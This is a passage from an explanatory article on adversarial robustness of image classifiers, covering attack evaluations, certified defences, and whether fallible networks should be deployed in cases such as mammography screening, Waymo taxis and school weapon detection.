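AutoAttack works by raising some other score above the score for "cat". In this kind of network, the easiest one to raise is "dummy cat", so the attack can succeed at this without changing the reported label. Yu and colleagues wrote an attack that lowers "cat" and "dummy cat" together, so that "fox" or another real class can score highest. Measured robust accuracy fell from 58.61% under AutoAttack to 29.52%. On another network of this type, it was 56.80% under AutoAttack, 35.60% under the new attack with 100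 steps, and 26.42% under a stronger version with 1,000 steps, and the true figure may be lower still.

AutoAttack is much more reliable for networks that have only had adversarial training. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) attacked 30 robust networks with a large pool of methods and kept the smallest successful change for each image. They then compared AutoAttack with the pool over a range of limits on the size of the change, using a scale where 100% means it matched the whole pool. When the limit applied to the change in each pixel value, AutoAttack scored between 98.3% and 99.7% on the 13 networks held out for testing. When the limit applied to the Euclidean length of the change, it scored as low as 93.7%. Even the pool gives only an upper bound on robustness, because it can't include attacks that nobody has invented.

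Rankings also depend heavily on the chosen budget. In the same study, Scionis and colleagues varied the size of the permitted Euclidean change, and 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places. The type of change affects the ranking too. Huang and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt and a Vision Transformer on ImageNet to resist shifts of up to 4/255 in each pixel value. Against those shifts, the ConvNeXt scored slightly higher (56.4% against 55.5%). Under an attack that limited the Euclidean length of the change to 2 instead, the ConvNeXt fell to 47.6% while the transformer stayed at 55.8%.

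### What the best networks achieve and what it costs

The most robust CIFAR-10 network that Bunzel lists has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) produced it by modifying Bartoldson and colleagues' network, the last one in the table of training images. The modification adds a step that replaces an internal feature with its average over the training images whenever the feature is close to that average. This raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% without further training.

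The added step has a slope of zero near the average, and other steps without a usable slope have made defences look stronger than they were. Square Attack doesn't use slopes, so testing with it gives some protection against this error. But Scionis and colleagues didn't include either version among the 30 networks they attacked, and the extra 1.6 points are less certain than the 73.71% that came from training alone.

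Newer work has not clearly beaten this record. The ranking Bunzel used includes no networks from after 2024. Huang and colleagues trained a Vision Transformer to imitate the internal features of a diffusion model. It reached 95.13% clean accuracy but 72.03% robust accuracy. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues call resistance to small pixel changes a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade of research. They add that many tests of defences still lack rigour.

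Bunzel's main contribution is to measure how much clean accuracy this resistance costs. He compared 184 robust networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design:

| Images and budget | Average loss of clean accuracy | Same, exact design matches only | Clean accuracy of the most robust network | Its robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 7.6 points | 7.9 points | 93.6% | 75.3% |
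| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 3.5 points | 4.0 points | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 17.5 points | 14.0 points | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 8.5 points | 8.5 points | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The average losses in accuracy range from 3.5 to 17.5 points, but 94 of the 184 comparisons use an ordinary network of a related design because nobody had published the accuracy of one with the same design. With exact matches only, the range is 4.0 to 14.0 points. Only two robust networks did better than their ordinary counterparts, by 0.4 points each. The averages also include old networks, and newer ones lose less. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet networks rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024.

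Whether the loss of clean accuracy is worth accepting depends on how often attacks happen. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 network has 99.5% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack, while the most robust one has 93.6% and 75.3%. If a share q of the images come from an attacker, the ordinary network labels 99.5% × (1 − q) of all images correctly, and the robust one labels 93.6% × (1 − q) + 75.3% × q. The robust network does better only if q is above about 7%. This comparison treats all errors as equally harmful, but an attacker chooses which images to alter, and one altered image at a security gate can do more harm than many ordinary mistakes.

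A user who expects no attacker may still worry about random changes such as sensor noise, which are much less likely than an attack to alter a label. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on 229 networks, measuring resistance to both attacks and random changes. Adversarial training usually improved both, even compared with methods designed for random changes. Those methods kept more clean accuracy but protected less against attacks, so they may suit a user who faces only noise.

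### A plateau near 90%

More computing power has improved robust accuracy steadily, which raises the question of how far it can go. Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of networks of different sizes on different numbers of artificial images and fitted a formula to their loss under attack:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and training set grow, and only E would remain if both were unlimited. The researchers also allowed E and B to depend on the quality of the artificial images. Even with perfect images, the fitted formula implies that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%.

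Getting close to that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. The best network in the experiments needed just over 10^21, so the estimate extends the curve to hundreds of millions of times more computation than was tested. It also assumes that training methods and network designs stay the same. The exact number is therefore unreliable, but the estimate makes it implausible that scale alone would produce full robustness, even on these tiny pictures.

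The researchers then looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network mislabeled under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a chat model that accepts pictures, tried to label the altered versions. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labeled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid because they no longer clearly matched their original labels.

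In 39% of the invalid images, the change had created a fairly clear picture of the wrong thing, and most of the human labellers gave the same label as the network. A change of 8/255 can do this on an image of 32 by 32 pixels, especially if the attack targets a robust network. Such a network responds more to features that people can see. Excluding the 727 images would raise the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

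If people would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. The agreement is suggestive but rests on three people who knew the study's purpose. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions of the 2,629 images, so some of their errors occurred because the pictures are small and unclear. The attacks targeted the network, so the 90.46% doesn't show how well these people would do against changes designed to fool them.

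### Robust networks and human categories

Adversarial training controls a network's labels only near existing photographs, but it might still teach the network categories like those people use. Reznik and colleagues tested this with their 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust networks confidently disagreed.

The evolutionary search adjusted the inputs to an image generator called BigGAN instead of individual pixels, so the pictures contained object-like forms rather than static. The researchers used four ImageNet networks and eight classes, including lion, golden retriever, container ship and race car. They made three pictures for each combination of a pair of networks and an ordered pair of classes. Ten people judged each picture by choosing between the two networks' answers, with no time limit.

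| Predictor | Share of people's choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101, on pictures targeting it | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L, on pictures targeting it | 50.8% |
| Swin-L, on pictures targeting it | 49.3% |
| ViT-B, on pictures targeting it | 48.6% |
| Majority of the other nine people | 85.0% to 86.8% |
| The same four networks, on pictures targeting the others | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks | 60.7% to 73.2% |

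The first four percentages had to average 50%, because whenever a person agreed with one of the two networks, they disagreed with the other. Each network could still have scored far from 50%. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one network's category preferences, with a realistic amount of disagreement, that network predicted 85.5% to 87.9% of the choices. The meaningful result is that none of the four networks came closer to human categories than its rivals did.

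Ambiguous pictures don't explain this, because the four networks still predicted between 45.3% and 54.5% of people's choices on pictures that all ten people put in the same class. When people said they were certain, the networks predicted 48.0% to 52.6% of their choices, while the majority choice of the other people predicted about 93%.

The 17 other networks give the fairest estimate of the general gap, because nobody chose the pictures to expose their flaws. All of them predicted people's judgements better than chance, but less well than other people did. Those with higher robust accuracy didn't agree more closely with people. The study tested only robust networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training brought their categories closer to human ones than ordinary training would have. It does show that a high RobustBench ranking isn't evidence of human-like judgement on unfamiliar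 pictures.

### Certificates from random noise

A certificate avoids the weakness of attack tests by proving that no change within a budget alters the label of a given image. Randomized smoothing is the method that works best on large networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved its standard guarantee. The method makes many copies of an image, adds fresh noise to every pixel value in each copy, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

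The guarantee comes from the noise, so it holds for any network. If an attacker moves the image by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by δ as well. When δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, and the share of copies with each label can't change much. The worst possible network is one whose boundary between the classes is flat and at right angles to the attacker's change. Let p_A be the share of copies with the most common label, p_B the share with the runner-up, and Φ(z) the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. After a change of Euclidean length ‖δ‖,

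share of the leading label ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

share of the runner-up ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ)

The label is safe as long as the first number is larger than the second. They become equal at the certified radius:

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies of a photograph "cat" and 1% "fox". Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. If an attacker makes a change of length 1, the classifier still labels at least 62.8% of the copies "cat" and at most 37.2% "fox". A change of length 1.16 could bring both to 50%.

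The program can only estimate p_A from a large sample, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the label "cat", then with 99.9% confidence the true share of other labels is below 6.9 in 100,000. The radius is then about 1.9. A million copies would raise it only to about 2.2, so more computing soon adds little.

More noise can extend the radius, but it also makes the copies harder to recognise. With σ at 0.25 and 99% of the copies labelled "cat", the radius is 0.58. With σ at 1, the radius would be 0.84 even if only 80% of the copies were labelled "cat", but with that much noise many photographs would no longer be labelled correctly.

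A radius of 1.16 allows little change to a full-size image. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, it lets each value shift by about three quarters of one brightness level. To cover every shift of up to 4/255 per value, the standard limit in attack tests, the radius would have to be 6.09. Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2023), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, raised that to 71% by using a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before the network classifies it. These percentages are not comparable with the 62.1% for the best ImageNet network under AutoAttack, because the permitted changes are different.

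Huang and colleagues note that certified methods often make classification much slower or perform worse than adversarial training against actual attacks. A user may therefore have to choose between a network with a proof of robustness and one that seems more robust but has no proof.

### Checking every case

Exact verification checks the network itself, without adding noise. For a single weighted sum, it takes one line of arithmetic. In the earlier example with 150,528 weights of 0.01 or −0.01, shifting every pixel value by ε can lower cat's lead by at most 1,505 × ε. A three-point lead is therefore safe against any shift below about 0.002, or half a brightness level.

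ReLUs make this harder, because each may be on for some permitted changes and off for others. Suppose that the pixel changes can move some internal value u anywhere between −1 and 1, and that

cat's lead = 1.5 − ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u)

A quick check treats the two ReLUs separately. Each can be as high as 1, so the check allows for a lead as low as −0.5 and can't certify the label. But the two ReLUs can't both be on at once. If u is positive, the lead is 1.5 − u, and if u is negative, it is 1.5 + u. The lead is at least 0.5 in both cases, so splitting the problem this way proves that the label is safe.

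An exact verifier repeats this on a large scale. It calculates quick bounds, splits any ReLU that could be on or off into two cases, and continues until it has proved every case or found a real adversarial example. A finished search settles whether an adversarial example exists, which a failed attack cannot do. But each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, so 30 of them give up to about a billion cases and 300 give up to 2 × 10^90. Good bounds eliminate most cases early, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

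Tools such as α,β-CROWN have verified convolutional networks with millions of weights on small images, but mostly for small budgets or for networks trained to be easy to check. The CIFAR-10 network with 73.71% robust accuracy has more than 300 million weights. It also uses a smooth function instead of the ReLU, so splitting its units into on and off cases would not give exact answers.

Another approach is to design a network whose robustness is simple to prove. In *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021), Bohang Zhang and colleagues used units that output the largest gap between their inputs and a stored set of values. If no pixel value changes by more than 8/255, no class score changes by more than 8/255 either, so the label can't change if the top score leads the others by more than 16/255. Their network had a certified accuracy of 40.06% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.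 That is far below the 75.28% of the best network under AutoAttack, but a better attack can't lower the certified figure.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate does not show that the network's original label was right. If the network labels a photograph of a cat "fox", a certificate with a radius of 1.16 proves that it will also label every image within that distance "fox". Published figures for certified accuracy exclude such cases because they count only images that the network labels correctly. In use, nobody has the correct label to compare with, and the program can certify a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

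The proof also assumes that the right label stays the same for every change within the budget. The 727 invalid images show that this can be false at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. If a permitted change turns a blurry horse into what most people would call a deer, a network certified for "horse" will still label the new picture "horse" and be wrong.

A certificate also doesn't cover changes outside the budget, however harmless they look. Brightening an ImageNet picture of a cat by a tenth of the full range moves every pixel value by 25.5 levels, more than six times the usual budget of 4. The Euclidean length of this change is about 39, compared with the certified radius of 1.16. A person would still see the same cat, but neither kind of proof would guarantee the label.

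## The case for using a network when no other method works

Anyone who waits for a fully robust classifier may wait for years, while hospitals have scans to read and cars have people to avoid. The usual defence of relying on a fallible network is that nothing else does the job. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. No other method does the task reliably.
2. The network does better than the baseline, meaning what would happen without it.
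3. The images in use resemble the images in the test.
4. Deliberate or worst-case failures will be rare or tolerable.
5. Developers can repair the failures they find.

So people should use the network.

Every validation result applies only when the network is used under conditions similar to the test's, and a new camera or hospital can change those conditions. Retraining can fix many common failures, but it can also introduce new errors, so the network needs a fresh test after each repair.

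### Why nobody can write the rule for "pedestrian"

A program that sorts numbers has a complete specification. The output must contain the same numbers as the input, each at least as large as the one before. Anyone can check a result against this rule, and a programmer can prove that the program always follows it.

There is no exact rule for identifying a cat from pixel values. A first attempt might require four legs, pointed ears and whiskers, but some cats have three legs or folded ears, and a cat asleep with its back to the camera may show none of these features. Each feature would also need its own rule, because "ear" is no easier to define in pixel values than "cat". "Pedestrian" is hard to define too. People may disagree about whether it includes someone pushing a bicycle or climbing out of a parked car, and a life-size figure on a poster looks like a pedestrian but isn't one.

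Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, discuss this problem for self-driving cars. They observe that a precise specification is often impossible, and that machine learning appeals to engineers for exactly this reason, since it works out the rule from examples. An ideal requirement would be

for every image i: M(i) = T(i)

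where M(i) is the network's answer and T(i) is the right one. But nobody can write T as a formula, and listing its values would take a label for every possible image. Burton and colleagues replace the ideal with a contract. If an image meets certain stated assumptions A, the answer must satisfy certain guarantees G with a high enough probability:

probability of G(i, M(i)), given A(i) > required level

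For a pedestrian detector, the assumptions could include how much of a person may be hidden. The guarantees could limit the share of pedestrians it misses and the error in their reported positions. An engineer can test all of this, but the contract doesn't define "pedestrian", so the test still relies on examples that people have labelled.

Without a full specification, a network can learn something nobody intended. Burton and colleagues trained a small network on street photographs and identified ten internal features that responded mainly to the lower half of a pedestrian's body. The features were active in 80% to 85% of cases when the lower half was visible, and in at most 25% when the researchers masked it. A detector that depends on seeing legs may miss pedestrians whose legs are hidden behind prams or parked cars.

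People couldn't write the rule either, and they drive anyway, so the lack of a specification is no reason to prefer a person to a network. But people have long experience of how other people go wrong. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, note that learned programs may fail in ways that don't follow the pattern of past human errors, or even of ordinary software errors.

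### No other classifier, or no other way to serve the purpose

The first premise is usually true if "method" means a hand-written program that sorts photographs into categories, but much less often true if the word means any way of achieving what the user wants.

A car needs to avoid hitting people. Radar can measure an object's distance and how fast it is approaching without identifying it, and a car can brake for anything solid in its path without classifying it as a pedestrian. Classification is still useful, because a person at the kerb may step into the road and a litter bin won't. But a car with radar relies on the classifier for less than a car without it. The operator could also run the car more slowly, employ a human driver or not offer the trip.

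Age checks are a similar case. Online services with child safety duties in Britain have to use a highly effective check, and a UK government report lists the usual methods. A network can estimate a person's age from their face, but a service can also check an identity document or a payment card, or pay a third party to verify the age. The drawbacks of these other methods for privacy and convenience may be good reasons to prefer the network, but they don't make it the only method that works.

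The first premise, that no other method works, is also hard to reconcile with validation, which needs correctly labelled images. If people can label the images, then people are another method, though perhaps too slow or expensive for millions of pictures. Nobody can measure how often the network is right if nobody can label them. The usual solution is to get the correct labels later. A biopsy can settle whether a shadow on a scan was cancer, and a tumour that appears a year after a clear scan suggests that the screening missed something. The premise then becomes that no other method works in time, which someone can believe while also claiming to know that the network works.

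### What the network has to beat

A network that misses 10% of tumours is worse than a specialist who misses 5%, but better than an exhausted specialist who misses 20%, and far better than no screening, which misses every tumour that screening could have found. Suppliers have an interest in choosing a weak baseline, so a claim that a network "beats humans" means little unless we know which humans it was compared with and under what conditions.

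The fairest baseline is probably the best alternative that the same people could carry out with the same money and time. It is also the hardest to measure, because in most places nobody has tried it. Studies usually compare the network with current practice instead, as in the two best-documented examples.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography (X-ray screening for breast cancer). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, a commercial program first scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk (AusDoc, *AI mammography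 cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). One radiologist then read each scan scoring 1 to 9, and two read each scan scoring 10. The program also helped radiologists spot suspicious areas.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

| Outcome | With the program | Two radiologists, no program |
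|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who were cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with the program was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The result is therefore compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues had set out to show that the program was not more than 20% worse, and it narrowly met that standard. They did not show that it reduced interval cancers, although headlines reported a 12% cut.

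The program clearly saved work. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists did 44% less reading and that the screening detected 29% more cancers. The second figure follows from the trial's other results. If 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women are the 19.5% that screening missed, the screening found about 6.4 per 1,000, compared with about 5.0 by the same calculation for the control group.

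Screening with the program found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but reduced interval cancers by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would apparently not have been diagnosed within two years if screening had missed them. Some would have been found at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have harmed the woman. The number of interval cancers isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities, so the gain in detection is harder to value than the saving in work.

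The trial measured a whole screening service, not the classifier alone. Radiologists read every scan, so they could catch some of the program's errors, and the program could also have improved or worsened their judgement. According to ecancer, the researchers think the results could justify using such programs, particularly where staff are short. AJMC quotes Jessie Gommers as saying that the programs could ease the pressure on radiologists. But the trial supports using the program only when at least one radiologist also reads the scans, not where there are no radiologists at all.

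### Waymo's driving record

The best-known evidence from outside medicine comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis and compares them with human drivers in the same cities. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were in about 180 crashes that caused an injury, compared with an estimated 1,020 for human drivers over the same distance. That is 0.67 crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, or 82% fewer.

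| City | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's rate varies little between cities, while the human rate in San Francisco is more than three times the rate in Phoenix. The percentages in the last column therefore depend as much on local drivers and streets as on the taxis. Waymo's overall rate would be 66% below the human rate in Phoenix and 90% below the human rate in San Francisco. The company weights the human figures towards the areas where its cars drive most, which is fairer than using a national average.

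Waymo analysed its own record, so the adjustments are worth checking. The largest raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers are thought not to report to the police. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would be 74%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the adjustment.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reached a similar conclusion after examining crashes from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. They also had 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police. For these crashes, the reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and the rate in Austin was 4% higher than for human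 drivers, though the Austin sample was small. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable.

The IIHS study was not fully independent either, because the mileage came from Waymo. Other companies don't publish theirs, so nobody outside them can calculate their crash rates. The evidence covers one company that chose to be measured, so it is a weak basis for conclusions about driverless cars in general. IIHS also warns that the current system for collecting crash data isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

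Waymo's baseline is the average of all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog called this bar "way too low" in a headline. Waymo accepts that a comparison with unimpaired drivers would be valuable, but nobody records how many miles they drive. It does cite an insurance study covering 25 million miles, in which its taxis had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than recent models, so a somewhat tougher baseline made little difference.

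The comparison leaves out freeways and combines many versions of the software. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths, which fits the earlier calculation that a fleet would need 275 million miles without a death just to match the national rate. Waymo also says the figures do not establish whether its cars are "safe enough", which it decides by a separate process before each release.

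The figures also don't measure a classifier on its own. A Waymo car has many sensors and planning software, and it can ask a remote worker for help. Mistaking a lamppost for a tree has no consequences. The record is good evidence for using the whole car on those streets, but we can't infer much from it about how often the car's networks misclassify objects.

### Whether attackers use tiny changes

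Much of the research on adversarial examples assumes an attacker who may alter an image only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to make changes that people can't notice, and could not find a convincing one. Someone who wants to confuse self-driving cars at a junction can put a bag over the stop sign or knock it down instead of calculating a subtle pattern for it. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture, because the viewers don't mind. Gilmer and colleagues add that wind blows stop signs over too, so a car must cope with a missing sign in any case. They doubt that resistance to invisible changes would be worth more errors on ordinary signs.

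Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) reach a similar view from security practice in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They argue that security staff have not prioritised defences against adversarial examples because real attackers use simple tactics. In a talk on this work, they said they had found no incident caused by adversarial examples in a public database of AI failures. They also examined a commercial detector of phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, most of which were unlike anything in its training set. Among a small number of the others, the researchers found tricks known for decades.

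This evidence has limits, and one of the talk's last slides reads "We cannot prove it (yet)". An incident enters a database only if somebody notices it and works out the cause, and tiny changes are the hardest cause to spot. Later support is not always independent. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says that no real attacker is known to have used gradients to evade a network intrusion detector, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this claim.

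Attackers evade image classifiers even if they never calculate a gradient. *Stealthy Porn* describes a search of 4,042,690 images from popular social media that found more than 4,000 sexual advertisements altered to get past automatic filters. The advertisers could use plainly visible distortions and noise because they only had to keep the pictures attractive enough for their customers. These changes worked against widely used detectors from Google and Yahoo.

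*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested seven detectors on up to 451,000 real phishing sites. These detectors compare a page's logo or overall appearance with those of known brands. They performed markedly worse on the real sites than on the tidier collections in earlier studies. Attackers had removed logos, changed their colours or written "facebook" in capitals. In a separate test, both simple changes and calculated ones could defeat the detectors that rely on logos.

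MITRE (2023), a non-profit that collects reports of attacks on AI systems, describes losses of more than $77 million after an attack on a tax authority's face recognition. Such collections need careful reading because, as *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) points out, they include both attacks by criminals and tests by researchers. In one case, staff at the security company Kaspersky attacked their own malware detector.

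Some evasions take no technical skill. Euronews (2026) reports that a mother in Britain caught her 12-year-old son drawing a moustache on his face with an eyebrow pencil, and that a facial age check then verified him as 15. The story comes from a study by the charity Internet Matters, in which 46% of 1,270 children thought age checks were easy to get around. The Age Verification Providers Association's *Response to Internet Matters report* objects that the accounts of drawn-on facial hair came only from families in focus groups, so they don't show how common the trick is. It also says that the trick would not work on a properly built check.

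Gilmer et al. and Apruzzese et al. are therefore probably right about how attackers work, but this does little to support the premise that deliberate failures will be rare. People look for ways to cause a wrong label wherever they can gain from one, and they can use a moustache or a missing logo, which no perturbation budget covers. The premise is most plausible where nobody benefits from an error, as in cancer diagnosis, where a patient has no reason to disguise a tumour.

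Whether such failures are tolerable depends on how much harm they do. Suppose human inspectors mislabel 4% of both ordinary and altered images, while a network mislabels 1% of ordinary images and all altered ones. If every error does the same harm, the network is better as long as attackers supply less than about 3% of the images. If an error on an altered image does 1,000 times as much harm as one on an ordinary image, the limit falls to about one image in 32,000.

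### When every copy fails together

If 1,000 checkpoints each have a guard with a 1% chance of falling for a particular disguise, about ten guards would let the wearer through, but the wearer can't know which ten. If every checkpoint instead uses a copy of the same network, with similar cameras and lighting, a disguise that fools one copy will fool them all. Even if only 1% of disguises work, an attacker who buys the same product can test disguises at home until one works and then walk through any checkpoint.

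The average error rate is the same in both cases, so validation can't distinguish them. It also can't show how much a second check helps. If two inspectors each miss 10% of weapons and their errors are independent, only 1% get past both. If a network misses 10%, a second copy given the same images misses the same 10%. Human errors aren't fully independent, since some cases are hard for everyone, but two people rarely share every weakness.

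Buying two different networks gives less protection than one might expect, because attacks that fool one image classifier often fool another. Ji and colleagues found that changes to a logo calculated to fool one phishing detector also fooled another.

Using copies of one network also has an advantage, because a repair can reach the whole fleet overnight, whereas every new driver has to learn about black ice separately. But any error the update introduces also reaches every car. An excellent record so far, such as Waymo's, doesn't rule out a shared failure in conditions that none of the cars has driven in.

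### Screening where there is no radiologist

The argument seems strongest for a clinic with no radiologist. The alternative there is no screening, so a network that finds any treatable cancer seems to be an improvement.

The MASAI results don't settle the matter, because a radiologist read every scan in the trial. Screening with both the program and a radiologist found about 6.4 cancers and raised about 15 false alarms per 1,000 women. Suppose the program alone would find the same cancers but flag 10% of healthy women. The clinic would then have about 99 false alarms per 1,000 women, and someone would have to examine each of these women, perhaps with a biopsy. If the clinic has nobody to do this, or can't treat the cancers it finds, the screening would worry women without helping them.

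A false normal result can also do harm that having no screening would not. A woman who finds a lump may put off seeing a doctor because the program classified her scan as normal.

If the clinic can take a digital mammogram, it can probably also send the image to a radiologist elsewhere, and even a week's delay is usually better than no reading. The program could then decide which scans the radiologist reads first. If the clinic can't send scans elsewhere, the argument has force, but it supports a trial of the program in such clinics, with follow-up of the women it clears. It doesn't justify applying the Swedish figures there. The premise about deliberate failures is strongest here, because nobody has a motive to fool the program.

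### Weapon detection in a school

Some schools use networks to detect guns in security camera footage. The case for them is that no guard can watch hundreds of screens all day. But the purpose is to prevent shootings, and a school can also control its entrances, search bags or encourage pupils to report threats. The network can detect a gun only when it is visible on camera, which may be seconds before the first shot.

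As with the rare lynx in camera-trap photographs, nearly all the alarms would be false. Suppose a district has 50 schools, each school's cameras record 10,000 separate scenes a day, and the network raises a false alarm on one scene in a million. Even at that extraordinarily low rate, the district would get a false alarm every other school day, or about 90 in a 180-day school year. If a visible gun appears once in ten years, there would be about 900 false alarms for each real one. Each false alarm may bring armed police to a child, as happened in Baltimore County when a system mistook a bag of crisps for a gun.

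Developers would also find it hard to show that the network beats the baseline. Real guns in schools are too rare for a test, so they have to use staged scenes, which differ from real ones in ways that nobody can fully check. A person carrying a gun also has a strong motive to avoid detection and can keep it under a coat, where every copy of the network in the district would miss it.

Preventing one massacre might outweigh 900 false alarms, as a supporter can argue, if the network would prevent one and the false alarms were harmless. But the size of the possible disaster doesn't make either condition more likely.

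### A task that could be left undone

A company might offer to judge from a photograph whether a job applicant is honest. No other method does this reliably, so the first premise is true, but the most likely reason is that a photograph doesn't contain the answer. The labels are also suspect, because if they record somebody's opinion of how honest each person looked, high accuracy on a test shows only that the network has learned to predict that opinion.

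An employer can leave this task undone and choose people in some other way. Leaving it undone produces no wrong labels, so the network can't win by making fewer errors than the baseline. It has to do more good when it is right than harm when it is wrong. If a correct label brings a benefit b and a wrong one does harm h, using the network is worthwhile only if its error rate is below

b ÷ (b + h)

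If a wrong label does 99 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the error rate must be below 1% for the network to do more good than harm. An applicant who loses a job to a false accusation of dishonesty could reasonably put the ratio higher.

Sorting images with a network can be worthwhile even when the task is optional. A biologist with ten million camera-trap photographs and no assistants could leave them unsorted, but the network's labels save years of work. A mislabelled fox does almost no harm, and the biologist can check a random sample to measure the error rate. These are good reasons to use the network, and they don't depend on the task being necessary.

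### Necessity and risk

Having no alternative can justify accepting a risk, but it does not reduce the risk. A pedestrian detector that misses one person in 10,000 misses just as many whether or not the engineers had another option. Similarly, a doctor may give a dying patient an untested drug because there is nothing else to try, but this does not make the drug safer.

Using a network often reduces risk, but only because the network is better than what it replaces. If Waymo's taxis injure fewer people than the drivers they replace, the streets become safer. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study that modelled the choice between introducing driverless cars when they are slightly safer than people and waiting for much safer ones. It found that introducing them early would prevent more harm, which is a serious argument against demanding perfection. But this benefit doesn't depend on whether other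 methods exist, and there would be no benefit if the network were worse than the drivers, however badly people needed transport.

The argument from necessity is often most persuasive where errors are least likely to be caught. A clinic without a radiologist needs the program more than a Swedish hospital does, but has nobody to notice the program's mistakes.

Earlier choices can also create the need. If a program does 44% of the reading, a health service may train fewer radiologists, and in 20 years nobody may be able to read the scans without it. That would be a reason to keep using the program, but it would not show that adopting it was necessary. Even a real need may be temporary, and the justification ends when another method becomes available.

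The people who bear the risk of a false alarm may not share the need for the network, either. A woman who chooses screening accepts that risk for the sake of her own health. The pupil whose bag of crisps was mistaken for a gun never agreed to it, and the school's lack of a better way to find guns is a weak justification for imposing it.

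## Limiting the harm of errors in a deployed system

A wrong label does harm only if someone or something acts on it. A car with radar may brake for a pedestrian whom its classifier has labelled a litter bin, and a radiologist may notice a tumour that the program missed. Engineers can therefore make a system safer by limiting the effects of the network's mistakes, without improving the network itself.

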